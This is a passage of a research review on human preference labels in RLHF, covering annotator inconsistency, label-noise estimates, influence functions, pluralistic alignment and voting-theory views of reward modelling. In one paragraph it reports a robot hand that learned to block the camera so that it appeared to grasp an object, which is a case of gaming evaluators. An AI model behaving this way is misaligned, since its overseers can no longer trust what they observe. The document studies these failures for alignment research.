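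In the main PRISM count, 136 pairs had scores at least 15 points apart. Of these, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. In the others, a participant had given different scores to different answers, as a trainer should.

The reported median of 56.4% probably comes from a larger set of pairs with the same problem. The main count has only 683 pairs, about one for every two participants, and 19.9% of them were inconsistent. A robustness check in the same paper has 43,933 pairs at the same threshold, about 31 per participant, and 54.9% of them were inconsistent, which is much closer to the median. Few people retype a question that often, but at the start of each PRISM conversation, up to four models answered the same prompt, and four answers make six pairs. If most of the pairs arose this way, the median mainly shows that people liked some answers better than others.

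The wording of the prompts also made almost no difference. The inconsistent share stayed between 54% and 55% at every similarity threshold from 0.6 to 1, even though prompts at 0.6 can differ considerably.

A stricter search found 44 cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model were the same. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 cases involved content that nobody could have a real preference about, and attributed another 14 to preferences made up on the spot. Some of the differences might also reflect the other answers shown, since a greeting may look better next to three bad answers than next to three good ones. The 44 cases show that people contradict themselves, but they can't be used to estimate how often,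 because the analysis left out identical repeats that received similar scores.

The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. Only seven pairs of prompts met the 0.7 threshold, and the researchers expected different ratings within four of them. In one pair, for example, one prompt asked how to win the trust of children under 12 and the other asked the same about teenagers aged 14 to 16. A person who rated those two prompts 15 points apart may have been showing good judgement. The median may also not refer to these seven pairs, because it equals 11 out of 30, and 30 is the average number of pairs per person at a looser threshold of 0.6.

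The other three pairs are more useful, because the researchers considered both prompts in each to be the same request in different words:

| Request | Mean rating, first wording | Mean rating, second wording | People more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app for security research | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

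About as many people contradicted themselves on the app as on the reactor. On the app, their changes went in both directions and almost cancelled out, so averaging enough ratings gives nearly the same result with either wording. On the reactor, the second wording lowered the average by 15 points, and adding more trainers would not remove that gap. The gap is a systematic error if the two requests are equivalent, as one researcher judged them to be. But some raters may have seen a difference, because one wording mentions "ignoring alarms" and the other "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms".

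### Are inconsistent trainers more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency pushes labels in one direction. They sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each person

inconsistency ratio = variance of her ratings within a theme / variance expected in a random set of her ratings

People whose ratio was below the median rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the others did. The correlation between a person's average ratio and average harm rating was −0.65.

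However, the ratio may partly measure how well a trainer distinguishes between requests. Suppose one trainer rates a request for a stranger's address 90, a request for general privacy advice 20, and a request somewhere in between 60. Another trainer rates all three 80 because they concern privacy. The first trainer will tend to have a higher ratio and a lower average, even though she may be the better judge.

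Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent people flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but their appendix gives lower numbers. In simulated votes among five people, 17 prompts flipped when only the more consistent half of raters voted, and 11 flipped when only the less consistent half voted. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 is about 11%, and the two counts together make roughly 18.6%. Some of those flips would probably also occur with a random half of the raters, because close votes are easily overturned. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

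They also tested whether age, education, politics or psychological traits predicted the ratio, and found almost no effect. In their model, the theme accounted for about 51% of the remaining variance in the ratio and the person for about 11%. The person's share is low partly because the ratio already divides by each person's own variability. Still, the result suggests that a developer would gain more from finding the topics on which people waver than from looking for a type of person who wavers.

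A direct test would be cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each trainer's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, five people rate 2,000 items each at $0.50 per rating, so repeating 5% adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They consider 15 to 20 repeats enough to judge one trainer, which seems optimistic. For a trainer whose true rate of agreement with herself is 80%, an estimate from 20 repeats is typically off by 9 percentage points, compared with 4 points for the 100 repeats each person gets in the example.

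### What a flagged label means

Most preference datasets contain no repeats, so researchers have to estimate errors from single labels. Pan and colleagues did this for five public datasets with a tool called Cleanlab:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Items | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.09% |
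| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset that the AI developer Anthropic released in 2022, records which of two answers people judged more helpful or less harmful. If 39% of its labels were wrong, a reward model trained on it would have very little reliable information to learn from.

In outline, Cleanlab trains a classifier on part of the data, uses it to predict the labels of the rest, and repeats this with different parts held out until every item has a prediction from a classifier that did not see its label. It flags an item if the classifier gives a different label unusually high probability. For example, if answers labelled "chosen" have an average predicted probability of 0.6 of being "chosen", an answer labelled "rejected" with a predicted probability of 0.7 looks like a mistake. A flag therefore means that a person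 and a classifier disagree, and either could be wrong. A classifier that had learned nothing would disagree with about half the labels in an evenly split dataset, and the figure for SHP is close to that.

There is a further problem with the HH-RLHF figure. The public training set has 160,800 comparisons, and 321,600 is exactly twice that number. Pan and colleagues train on single answers, so they probably split each comparison into one answer labelled "chosen" and another labelled "rejected". This can create apparent errors where none exist. Suppose a trainer compares an answer of quality 9 with one of quality 8, and then a 3 with a 2, and picks the better answer both times:

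| Quality of answer | Label after splitting | What a classifier would expect |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Chosen | Chosen |
| 8 | Rejected | Chosen |
| 3 | Chosen | Rejected |
| 2 | Rejected | Rejected |

Half of the annotator's labels look wrong although she made no mistakes. This may explain why the two datasets with very high rates consist of comparisons, while the other three contain ratings of individual answers.

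Labels can also be flagged as noise because they reflect a minority view. Suppose one trainer in five prefers short answers, the rest prefer long ones, and all of them report their preferences accurately. A classifier that cannot tell who gave each label will learn to predict the long answer, and 20% of the labels will look like noise. Asking the same trainers again would distinguish minority preferences from mistakes, because trainers are much more likely to repeat a preference than a mistake.

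The distinction matters because Pan and colleagues use the flagged share to decide how much data their method leaves out. This rule would discard 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, but they didn't test it on that dataset. They tested it on the three datasets with low flagged shares, after adding random errors. Their results show that the method can remove those errors, but not how it would affect a minority's labels.

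### Tracing a label's effect on the reward model

Human review gives a much lower error rate for the same dataset. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025), reviewers looked at 100 random comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They judged 13 labels wrong and 69 right, and called 18 pairs a tie. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is wide, at about 8% to 21%. This rate also measures disagreement, since the reviewers could be wrong, but they at least read both answers.

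The purpose of the study was to find the wrong labels more efficiently. An influence function estimates how much a reward model's predictions would change if one label counted slightly more. Min and colleagues start with a small reference set of comparisons that they trust, and calculate for each training label

influence = −(gradient of reference loss) × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the label's loss)

The gradients measure how fast each loss changes with the parameters, and H measures the curvature of the training loss. A positive influence means that giving the label more weight would make the model worse on the reference set.

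Suppose the reward model has a single parameter, the weight it puts on length. The reference set favours concise answers, so increasing the weight raises the reference loss at a rate of 0.3. A trainer has picked a long answer, so increasing the weight lowers the loss on her label at a rate of 0.5. With H = 0.5, the influence is −0.3 × 2 × (−0.5) = +0.3, and her label looks suspicious. If she had picked the short answer, the influence would be −0.3.

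Real reward models have far more parameters. Min and colleagues adjusted 42 million, so H would have almost two quadrillion entries. They approximated its inverse and compressed each label's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes, which cut the time for 100,000 labels from about 29 hours to 11.

The main test used 15,000 helpfulness comparisons, with 6.6% of the labels flipped to favour longer answers. In a second version, 4.2% were flipped to favour flattering or overly agreeable answers. A flipped label had a higher influence than an untouched one 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery, compared with 50% by chance. When the method was applied to the original labels, reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels wrong, compared with 13 of those chosen at random. They judged 38 of the 100 suspicious labels correct, so deleting flagged labels without checking them would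 be a mistake.

The method can only find errors relative to the reference set. When Min and colleagues replaced the concise reference set with one in which the better answers were long, the 80% fell to 20%, and the method flagged mostly labels that nobody had flipped. A reference set from a different dataset gave 62%. About 50 reference comparisons were enough for good results. This keeps the cost low, but it also gives whoever picks them a lot of power over which trainers appear to be wrong.

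Retraining shows the same dependence. Min and colleagues reversed the most suspicious labels and measured held-out accuracy on two sets, one in which the more helpful answer was short and one in which it was long:

| Training labels | Accuracy, short answer better | Accuracy, long answer better |
|---|---|---|
| With planted length bias | 49.9% | 44.9% |
| Same, after reversing the most suspicious 9.8% | 64.1% | 38.1% |
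| Original labels | 58.5% | 41.8% |

The corrected labels do better than the originals in the first column and worse in the second. If both sets count equally, even the model trained on the original labels scores 50%, the same as chance. The corrections seem to have changed the model's preference for short answers more than its ability to identify good ones.

### Guiding a trainer who is not an expert

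Influence scores might also help people change their feedback strategy. Min and colleagues simulated an expert, Alice, and a non-expert, Bob, who both judge answers by correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity but weight them differently. Alice's weights are 1.04, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33, respectively. If one answer is a point more correct than another but four points wordier, and the two are otherwise equal, she scores it 0.28 lower (1.04 − 4 × 0.33 = −0.28) and prefers the other. Bob labels 8,218 pairs, while Alice has time for only 432.

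The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a reward model on Bob's labels.
2. Calculate the influence of each of his labels, with Alice's labels as the reference set.
3. Split his labels at the median into a more harmful and a less harmful half.
4. Find the weights that best separate the two halves, and give them to Bob as his new strategy.

Averaged over five versions of Bob, this raised his agreement with Alice by 15.8% but the reward model's accuracy by only 2.2%. Simpler methods, which looked for labels unlike Alice's, lowered both.

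The simulation makes Bob's task easier than a real trainer's. He and Alice give every answer the same four scores and differ only in how they weight them, while real people would also disagree about how correct an answer is. Bob also adopts his new weights immediately and applies them without error. A person would have to learn from examples of her own harmful labels, which nobody in this study tried to do.

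### Human labels beside AI feedback

Differences between human trainers would matter less if a language model could do the labelling. Developers already use models to assist or replace human labellers. Among the public datasets, people labelled HelpSteer, a model labelled UltraFeedback, and PKU-SafeRLHF combines human and model labels. For mathematics and code, automatic checks can provide a reward that does not depend on opinion.

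Ghafouri and colleagues accept that human preference data may become less important as these methods spread, but maintain that it is still central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation in 2026. This is plausible, because no automatic check can determine whether a reply to a grieving person is kind. But this is their judgement, and they give no figures for how much of any developer's current reward model comes from human labels. Those figures can't be derived from a list of public datasets.

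AI labels also have weaknesses. Min and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro could detect the flipped labels by asking them which of two answers was more helpful. At the same false-positive rate, influence functions detected 5 to 26 percentage points more of the flipped labels. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

The low flag rate for UltraFeedback does not prove that its labels are good either. If a model always prefers longer answers, its mistakes are predictable, so a classifier trained on its labels learns the same mistakes and rarely disagrees with them. Replacing a thousand trainers with one model removes the variance between trainers, but if the model has a bias, it affects every label.

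### Whether the choice of trainers changes the model

PRISM recruited participants from 75 countries partly so that researchers could study who prefers what, and Chua and colleagues cite it as evidence that preferences depend on the person and the context. Differences in preferences alone don't show that a model would behave differently if other people trained it. Ali and colleagues tested this directly in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values* (2026) by tuning models on feedback from different groups and comparing them. According to *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), that work shows that the trainers' demographic make-up can change how a model behaves. The rating scale, the handling of disagreement and the training method can also change a model's behavior, so a fair comparison has to keep them fixed. It also needs more than one model per group, for the same reason that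 one TAMER agent per trainer is not enough.

A survey that Chua and colleagues cite shows how large the effect could be on a contested question. In 2024, young Malaysians were almost evenly split between keeping privileges for the Bumiputera, the Malay and indigenous groups whom the law favours, and treating everyone equally (49% to 48%). However, 73% of Malay respondents supported the privileges, while 65% of East Malaysians supported equal treatment. If a developer asked nine randomly chosen Malay respondents, a majority would favour the privileges 93% of the time. With nine East Malaysians, a majority would favour equal treatment 83% of the time. A reward model trained on either panel's majority view would not reflect the near-even split in the country.

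Chua and colleagues measured how often choosing a single best answer hides other acceptable ones. For example, a Malaysian asked when Malaysia became independent might accept 1957, when Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. A language model wrote prompts based on topics from Malaysian online discussions, and three models answered each one. For each prompt, three people from a group of 20 Malaysians marked every answer as acceptable or not. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each approved by two or more of the three people. Chua and colleagues call the approved answers that don't come first a "hidden consensus".

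Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, each answer would have had a 72% chance of being accepted by a majority, and about 80% of prompts would have had at least two such answers, close to the observed 79%. The 79% therefore shows that people accepted most answers, but it can't show that they did so for shared reasons.

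Answer A was the single winner on 57 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14, although B received the most approvals overall. Ties probably explain this, since they are very common with three voters. If ties go to the earlier letter, random approval at a 65% rate would make A the winner on about 56 prompts.

The written reasons that participants gave for each rating are better evidence. In some of them, participants attribute a losing answer's appeal to local custom or practical circumstances. These examples support the main argument that a losing answer may be perfectly good, but they do not show how common such cases are.

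How much is lost also depends on how the developer uses the ratings. Chua and colleagues did not train a model, and their single-winner rule discards more than ordinary reward modelling, which scores every answer. A reward model that gives 1957 a score of 0.9 and 1963 a score of 0.8 has kept both answers. In RLHF with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, weakening the penalty brings the trained policy closer to the single winner. With these scores, a starting model that gives the two answers equally often would end up giving 1963 about 48% of the time at a penalty strength of λ = 1, but only 12% at λ = 0.05.

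## What trainer differences mean for specifying values

In experiments with games, if two people teach the same goal to the same kind of agent and one person's agents reliably earn less, we can infer that her feedback was worse for that learner. The same reasoning seems to apply to chatbots. People who label answers probably differ as much as people who train game agents, so a developer should find the good trainers and rely on them.

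This inference depends on the shared goal. Knox and Stone include this goal in their definition of the problem, where the trainer already understands how the experimenter will measure performance. But a TAMER agent seeks only approval, so the trainer alone defines its optimal policy. She can teach any behaviour its model can represent, and can change her mind halfway. So the robot that scores −8 is following its optimal policy for the trainer who wants all nine squares inspected.

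There is no agreed reward function R for whether a chatbot should encourage someone to report a relative for tax fraud. If two trainers teach the chatbot opposite answers, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may disagree about what it should do. We can't tell which by measuring total environment reward, because there is no environment reward in this case.

Agents can also differ widely for reasons other than their trainers' values, as the networks in the Set experiment did. So even a large difference between two agents is weak evidence that their trainers hold different values.

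Labels are ambiguous in the same way. Suppose 60% of the labels for a pair of answers favour A. At least three kinds of population would produce this result:

| Trainers | Two trainers agree | A trainer agrees with herself |
|---|---|---|
| All prefer A, but each label has a 40% chance of being wrong | 52% | 52% |
| 60% always prefer A, 40% always prefer B | 52% | 100% |
| 20% always prefer A, the rest guess | 52% | 60% |

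We can't tell these populations apart by comparing trainers, but we can by asking each trainer the same question twice, if she has forgotten her first answer. This still doesn't distinguish a value from a mistake that she repeats. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., 2023) describes a robot hand whose trainers used flat images to judge its attempts to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, which looked the same to the trainers as reaching for it. They could have been perfectly consistent and still approved of something they did not want. A second camera angle would have revealed the mistake, whereas people who disagree about values may go on disagreeing even when they have all the facts.

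### Differences as error

Developers who fit one reward model to everyone's labels are, in practice, treating disagreement as error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) covers a common refinement that gives each trainer a separate rationality parameter, β.

There is a good case for this view. Casper and colleagues cite three language-model projects in which trainers agreed with each other or with researchers 63% to 77% of the time. If all the disagreement came from independent errors, each person would be right about 76% to 87% of the time, and more labels could compensate for those errors. People paid a fixed amount per item also have a reason to hurry. Casper and colleagues consider careless mistakes and poorly chosen trainers tractable problems, unlike others they call fundamental. Developers can also learn more from each label. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback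 in AI alignment* (2025) reports more stable rewards from well-chosen comparisons than from random pairs when the budget is nearly unlimited, and proposes another method for choosing pairs when the budget is small.

But a rationality parameter can't represent a trainer who wants the opposite. For any β of zero or more, the formula predicts that a trainer will pick the better answer at least half the time. If she picks the other answer 95% of the time because she values something else, the best-fitting β is 0, which describes someone who guesses at random.

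Selecting trainers has a similar problem. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI described choosing trainers for their agreement with researchers. This selection raises agreement whether the excluded trainers were careless or had different values.

### Differences as information about values

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that training a model on average preferences treats useful information as noise and discards it. They point out that one general model now serves people with very different goals, that many societies value pluralism for its own sake, and that exposure to other views improves deliberation. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) linked every rating to a profile of the person who gave it, so that researchers can see whose preferences a model learns.

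In their survey, most participants agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness are important, with average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. Value alignment averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. These ratings suggest that error is a plausible explanation when people disagree about whether an answer is factual, but a less plausible one when they disagree about whose values it should reflect.

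Sorensen and colleagues define three ways in which a model could preserve such differences. Suppose a user asks whether to move her unwilling father into a care home:

- An **Overton-pluralistic** model presents all the reasonable answers.
- A **steerable** model answers from a perspective that the user chooses, such as a religious tradition.
- A **distributional** model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 70% would say yes, it says yes 70% of the time.

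*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several perspectives, whereas an earlier system needed an additional model to merge them.

Preserving all the differences between trainers would also preserve their errors. If 30% of trainers misremember the safe dose of a medicine, a distributional model would recommend the wrong dose 30% of the time. Sorensen and colleagues avoid this in their definition of Overton pluralism by separating answers that people can verify from those that are merely reasonable, but someone has to decide which answers belong in each group, which perspectives to permit, and which population to use. They acknowledge these difficulties, and warn that separating the answers badly can create false balance and that a distributional model may repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them.

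Some differences in ratings reflect only how people use the scale. Kirk and colleagues concede that their 100-point ratings are harder to compare between people than rankings are.

### Answers without a preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should first ask whether a label expresses a preference at all. They cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly related. Later research found that people's choices about a treatment depend on whether it is described as having a "90% survival rate" or a "10% mortality rate", which mean the same thing. Labels on unfamiliar moral questions could be just as unstable.

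They distinguish four kinds of response and recommend a different treatment for each:

- If the trainer has no preference, leave out her label or give it less weight.
- If she forms a preference on the spot, improve the question and interpret her answer cautiously.
- If she misreads the task, fix the task or screen the trainers.
- If she has a genuine preference, train on it, and use pluralistic methods when people's preferences conflict.

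Trainers with stable preferences may also interpret the same instruction differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both would pass a consistency check. Giving each a personalised reward model would treat an unclear instruction as a difference in values.

The usual reply is that inconsistent answers can still be informative. Someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reading for preferences formed on the spot. Pure guessing also does limited harm unless something, such as the wording, biases the guesses. In the table above, 80% of the third population guesses, but the pooled labels still favour the answer everyone else wants.

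Removing inconsistent trainers also has a drawback. When honesty and kindness conflict, a trainer may give inconsistent answers because she cares about both. Keeping only consistent answers would favour people who find the question easy.

### Feedback as evidence about an uncertain goal

A different approach is to stop treating feedback as the goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) develops this idea for handwritten reward functions. In its example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it only on grass and dirt, so her reward function doesn't mention lava. A robot that optimizes the function as written will drive through lava if that is the shortest route.

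Their method treats Alice's function w̃ as evidence about the reward w* that she really has in mind. It assumes that she is likelier to write a function if it leads to good behaviour in the world where she tested it:

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward of the behaviour that w̃ produces there)

That world has no lava. Candidate rewards that differ only on lava therefore make w̃ equally likely, so the robot stays just as uncertain about lava. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per move and can take four moves across one square of lava or six moves around it. If lava carries no penalty, the routes are worth −4 and −6. If the penalty is 10 points, they are worth −14 and −6. A robot that plans for the worse possibility takes the detour. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that agents that combined this inference with cautious planning did much better than agents that took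 the reward literally.

For trainers, this means that approval is evidence about what a trainer wants in the situations she has considered. In other situations, the agent should be careful or ask her. The agent's model of how she gives feedback includes her mistakes and her feedback strategy, so the agent need not copy them.

However, the method assumes one designer with one true reward, which she "knows implicitly" (*Active Inverse Reward Design*, 2018). Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that people always know what they want, and Sorensen and colleagues doubt that one reward fits everyone. Suppose 600 of 1,000 trainers prefer A and 400 prefer B, and the agent assumes that one answer is right and each trainer has a 60% chance of picking it. The log-odds in favour of A are 200 × ln(0.6/0.4), or about 81, so the agent becomes practically certain that A is right, even though 400 people firmly prefer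 B. The agent could instead assume that there are several groups with different goals, but Casper and colleagues cite a proof that comparisons can't identify such a mixture without additional context. Even if the agent knew every group's goal, it would still need a rule for choosing between them.

### How pooling treats a minority

Suppose a chatbot can give answer A or answer B. Compared with B, A makes 60% of users better off by 1 unit and 40% worse off by 3 units. All the users know what they want and label without error.

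A gets 60% of the votes, so a reward model fitted to the pooled comparisons gives it a reward log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher than the alternative. But A's average effect on welfare is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. If the minority lost 300 instead of 3, the difference in reward would still be 0.41, because votes don't record how much each person gains or loses.

With a weak penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the chatbot would then give answer A almost every time.

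In this example, trainers who make errors would produce a better result. Suppose they choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1. Those who gain 1 from A pick it 73% of the time, and those who lose 3 pick it 5% of the time. A gets 0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 46% of the votes and loses, because trainers who feel more strongly make fewer errors. At β = 2, all trainers make fewer errors, so the votes reflect strength of feeling much less, and A wins with 53%.

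*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys a general result of this kind. It concerns the ratio of the best achievable average welfare to the average welfare of the answer that standard training picks without a penalty. With three or more answers, the worst-case ratio grows at least in proportion to β once β is large. Better instructions and more careful trainers reduce errors, but when people's interests conflict, they can also make pooled comparisons a worse guide to average welfare.

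The figure of −0.6 isn't a hidden R either, because it depends on the assumptions that one person's loss of 3 really is three times as large as another's gain of 1 and that adding them up is fair. If the minority exaggerates threefold and loses only 1, the average effect of A is +0.2.

Casper and colleagues give an earlier example of the same limit. A trainer always values one type of action at 1. She values another type at 10 in 40% of cases, but in the other 60% she overlooks its value and counts it as 0. Her comparisons favour the first type, although the second is better on average. Casper and colleagues call standard reward modelling doubly misspecified, because a reward function represents even one person's values poorly, and a single function cannot represent a diverse society.

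### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a trainer's judgement but that the reward model doesn't see, such as her identity, her instructions or the day of the week. In the paper's main example, a company trains a chatbot to advise college applicants. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention it less, which helps the majority slightly and hurts poorer students a great deal.

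They prove that standard training on comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average share of votes against the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Under these assumptions, training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted average share of votes matches the observed one, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted share, the scores follow the Borda ranking.

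With two answers, this is the same as majority rule. With more, it can be quite different. Suppose 60% of trainers prefer A to C and 40% prefer C to A. The language model then generates a third answer, D, a clumsier version of C that everyone ranks just below it:

| Answer | Share against A | Share against C | Share against D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| C | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
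| D | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

C now gets the highest reward, although A still beats it 60 to 40. Casper and colleagues wrote that the majority wins when preferences differ, but in this example it does not.

A's supporters could change the result by lying. If they claim to prefer D to C, C's average falls to 40% and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this gives trainers an incentive to misreport their preferences.

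C may be the fairer choice here, since everyone ranks it first or second. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours answers that many people find acceptable, and cite the criticism that this rewards bland answers. They also describe a training loss that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, so adding another paraphrase barely changes the rewards. To use this loss, the developer has to define how similar two answers are, and it may not help in this example, where everyone can tell C from D.

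In practice, a reward model can't score every answer independently, because the same parameters determine all the scores. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, because of this, a simple linear reward model can score an answer that everyone prefers below the alternative.

Pooling works well when the error view's assumptions hold. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons rank answers by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. Contested answers break this condition because opinions about them vary more. In one of their simulations, the options were numbers between 0 and 1, and each option's average value was the number itself. Everyone agreed on the value of options below 0.8, but half the trainers valued the rest at twice their average and half at zero. The learned rewards followed the Borda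 count, the share of comparisons an option wins, which is 0.8 for option 0.7 and only 0.5 for option 0.9. They also prove that, without such conditions, no method can always recover the average ranking from comparisons, even with unlimited data.

### Ways to handle conflicting preferences

Applied to the 60–40 example, the main proposals lead to different answers:

| Method | Answer | Average effect | What it assumes |
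|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling, with a weak penalty | Almost always A | About −0.6 | Disagreement is error |
| Separate reward models | A for the 60%, B for the 40% | +0.6 | The system knows who is asking, and the answer affects only her |
| Distribution over rewards, with caution | B, if the model recognises A as contested | 0 | Contested answers are risky |
| Protecting the worst-off group | B | 0 | The groups are known, and their gains and losses are comparable |
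| Explicit majority rule | A | −0.6 | Every vote counts equally, whatever is at stake |

Separate reward models do best here, but they depend on identifying the user. If the system misclassifies a share e of each group, the average effect is 0.6 − 1.8e. When it misclassifies one user in three, it does no better than always giving answer B. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, infer a user's type and let the reward depend on it, because averaging gives inaccurate rewards for subgroups. Personalizing the reward makes sense for questions of taste, but if a user wants help harassing a neighbour, her own preferences shouldn't decide the answer.

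Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both separate models and a distribution over rewards on HH-RLHF, where some trainers judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Their distributional method learns a range of possible rewards for each answer instead of a single number. In one version, the range is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the probability that a trainer prefers a to b is

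Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version gives each answer a probability for each of several fixed reward levels. A cautious developer can then rank answers by the bottom 1% of their range, which penalises answers that some trainers or standards rate very low.

The researchers showed each reward model pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. They also checked how often it picked the answer that trainers had judged more helpful on ordinary prompts:

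| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| All labels, standard training | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| All labels, fixed reward levels | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Same, with caution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious model made harmful choices roughly half as often as the standard model, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 2 points lower. Without caution, the distributional model did worse than the standard one on both measures. The method also detected that the labels followed different standards. In the version with normal distributions, answers alone explained 89% of the variation in reward for helpfulness labels and 77% for harmlessness labels, but only 53% when the researchers pooled the two sets of labels.

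This is encouraging evidence about mixed instructions, but weaker evidence about conflicting values. The researchers tested which answers the reward models preferred, but did not use the models to train a chatbot. Caution may also hurt a minority that needs a contested answer. For example, most applicants would rather not see information about the Pell Grant, so a cautious model might also leave it out. *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward Modeling* also uses a distribution, here to represent a whole crowd's preferences.

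A rule that protects the worst-off group would keep the Pell Grant information, because poorer students lose most without it. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chua and colleagues mention, is named after this principle of maximising the minimum. The rule is so strict that, in the 60–40 example, it would choose B even if the majority gained 100 from A and the minority lost only 0.01.

A milder option is Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them. Suppose one answer gives everyone a utility of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, but multiplying the utilities of one person from each half gives 4 for the first answer and 3 for the second, so Nash welfare favours the equal outcome.

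Rules like these need more information than single votes provide. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per person can identify the mix of preferences, under certain conditions on how people choose. This mathematical result gives developers a practical reason to record who gave each label, information that anonymous pooling discards.

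Developers can also choose the voting rule openly. *Differential Voting* (2026) reports experiments in which different training losses reproduced different classical voting rules, so choosing a loss also means choosing a rule. Halpern and colleagues say many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. This produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of head-to-head contests they win. In the example with three answers, it makes A the winner again.

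Majority preferences can also form a cycle. If three equal groups rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. A maximal lottery handles this by choosing an answer at random, with probabilities set so that no other mixture of answers would beat it on average. Here it gives each answer a third of the time. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that such cycles become almost certain as the number of trainers grows. This can't be true for every population, because with three answers and all rankings equally likely, the probability of a cycle levels off at about 9%.

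When one answer beats all the others, a maximal lottery always picks it, so it gives the minority in the 60–40 example nothing. Even so, Halpern and colleagues report that no method using one comparison per person has a better worst-case guarantee on average welfare. That guarantee weakens as β grows, and it guarantees nothing when trainers never err. A better voting rule cannot recover how strongly people feel if the votes don't contain that information. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the related point that pluralistic methods change who votes but don't by themselves fix the problems of combining votes.

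Some developers write down principles for the model to follow, an approach called constitutional AI. This makes the rules public and easier to criticise but, as Halpern and colleagues note, people still have to agree on the principles and on what to do when they conflict. When Kirk and colleagues asked participants to write their own instructions for an AI, common themes were factuality, professionalism, humanness and harmlessness. A principle such as "be harmless" would probably win broad support, but it doesn't settle whether the chatbot should give answer A when 60% of people gain a little from it and 40% lose a lot.
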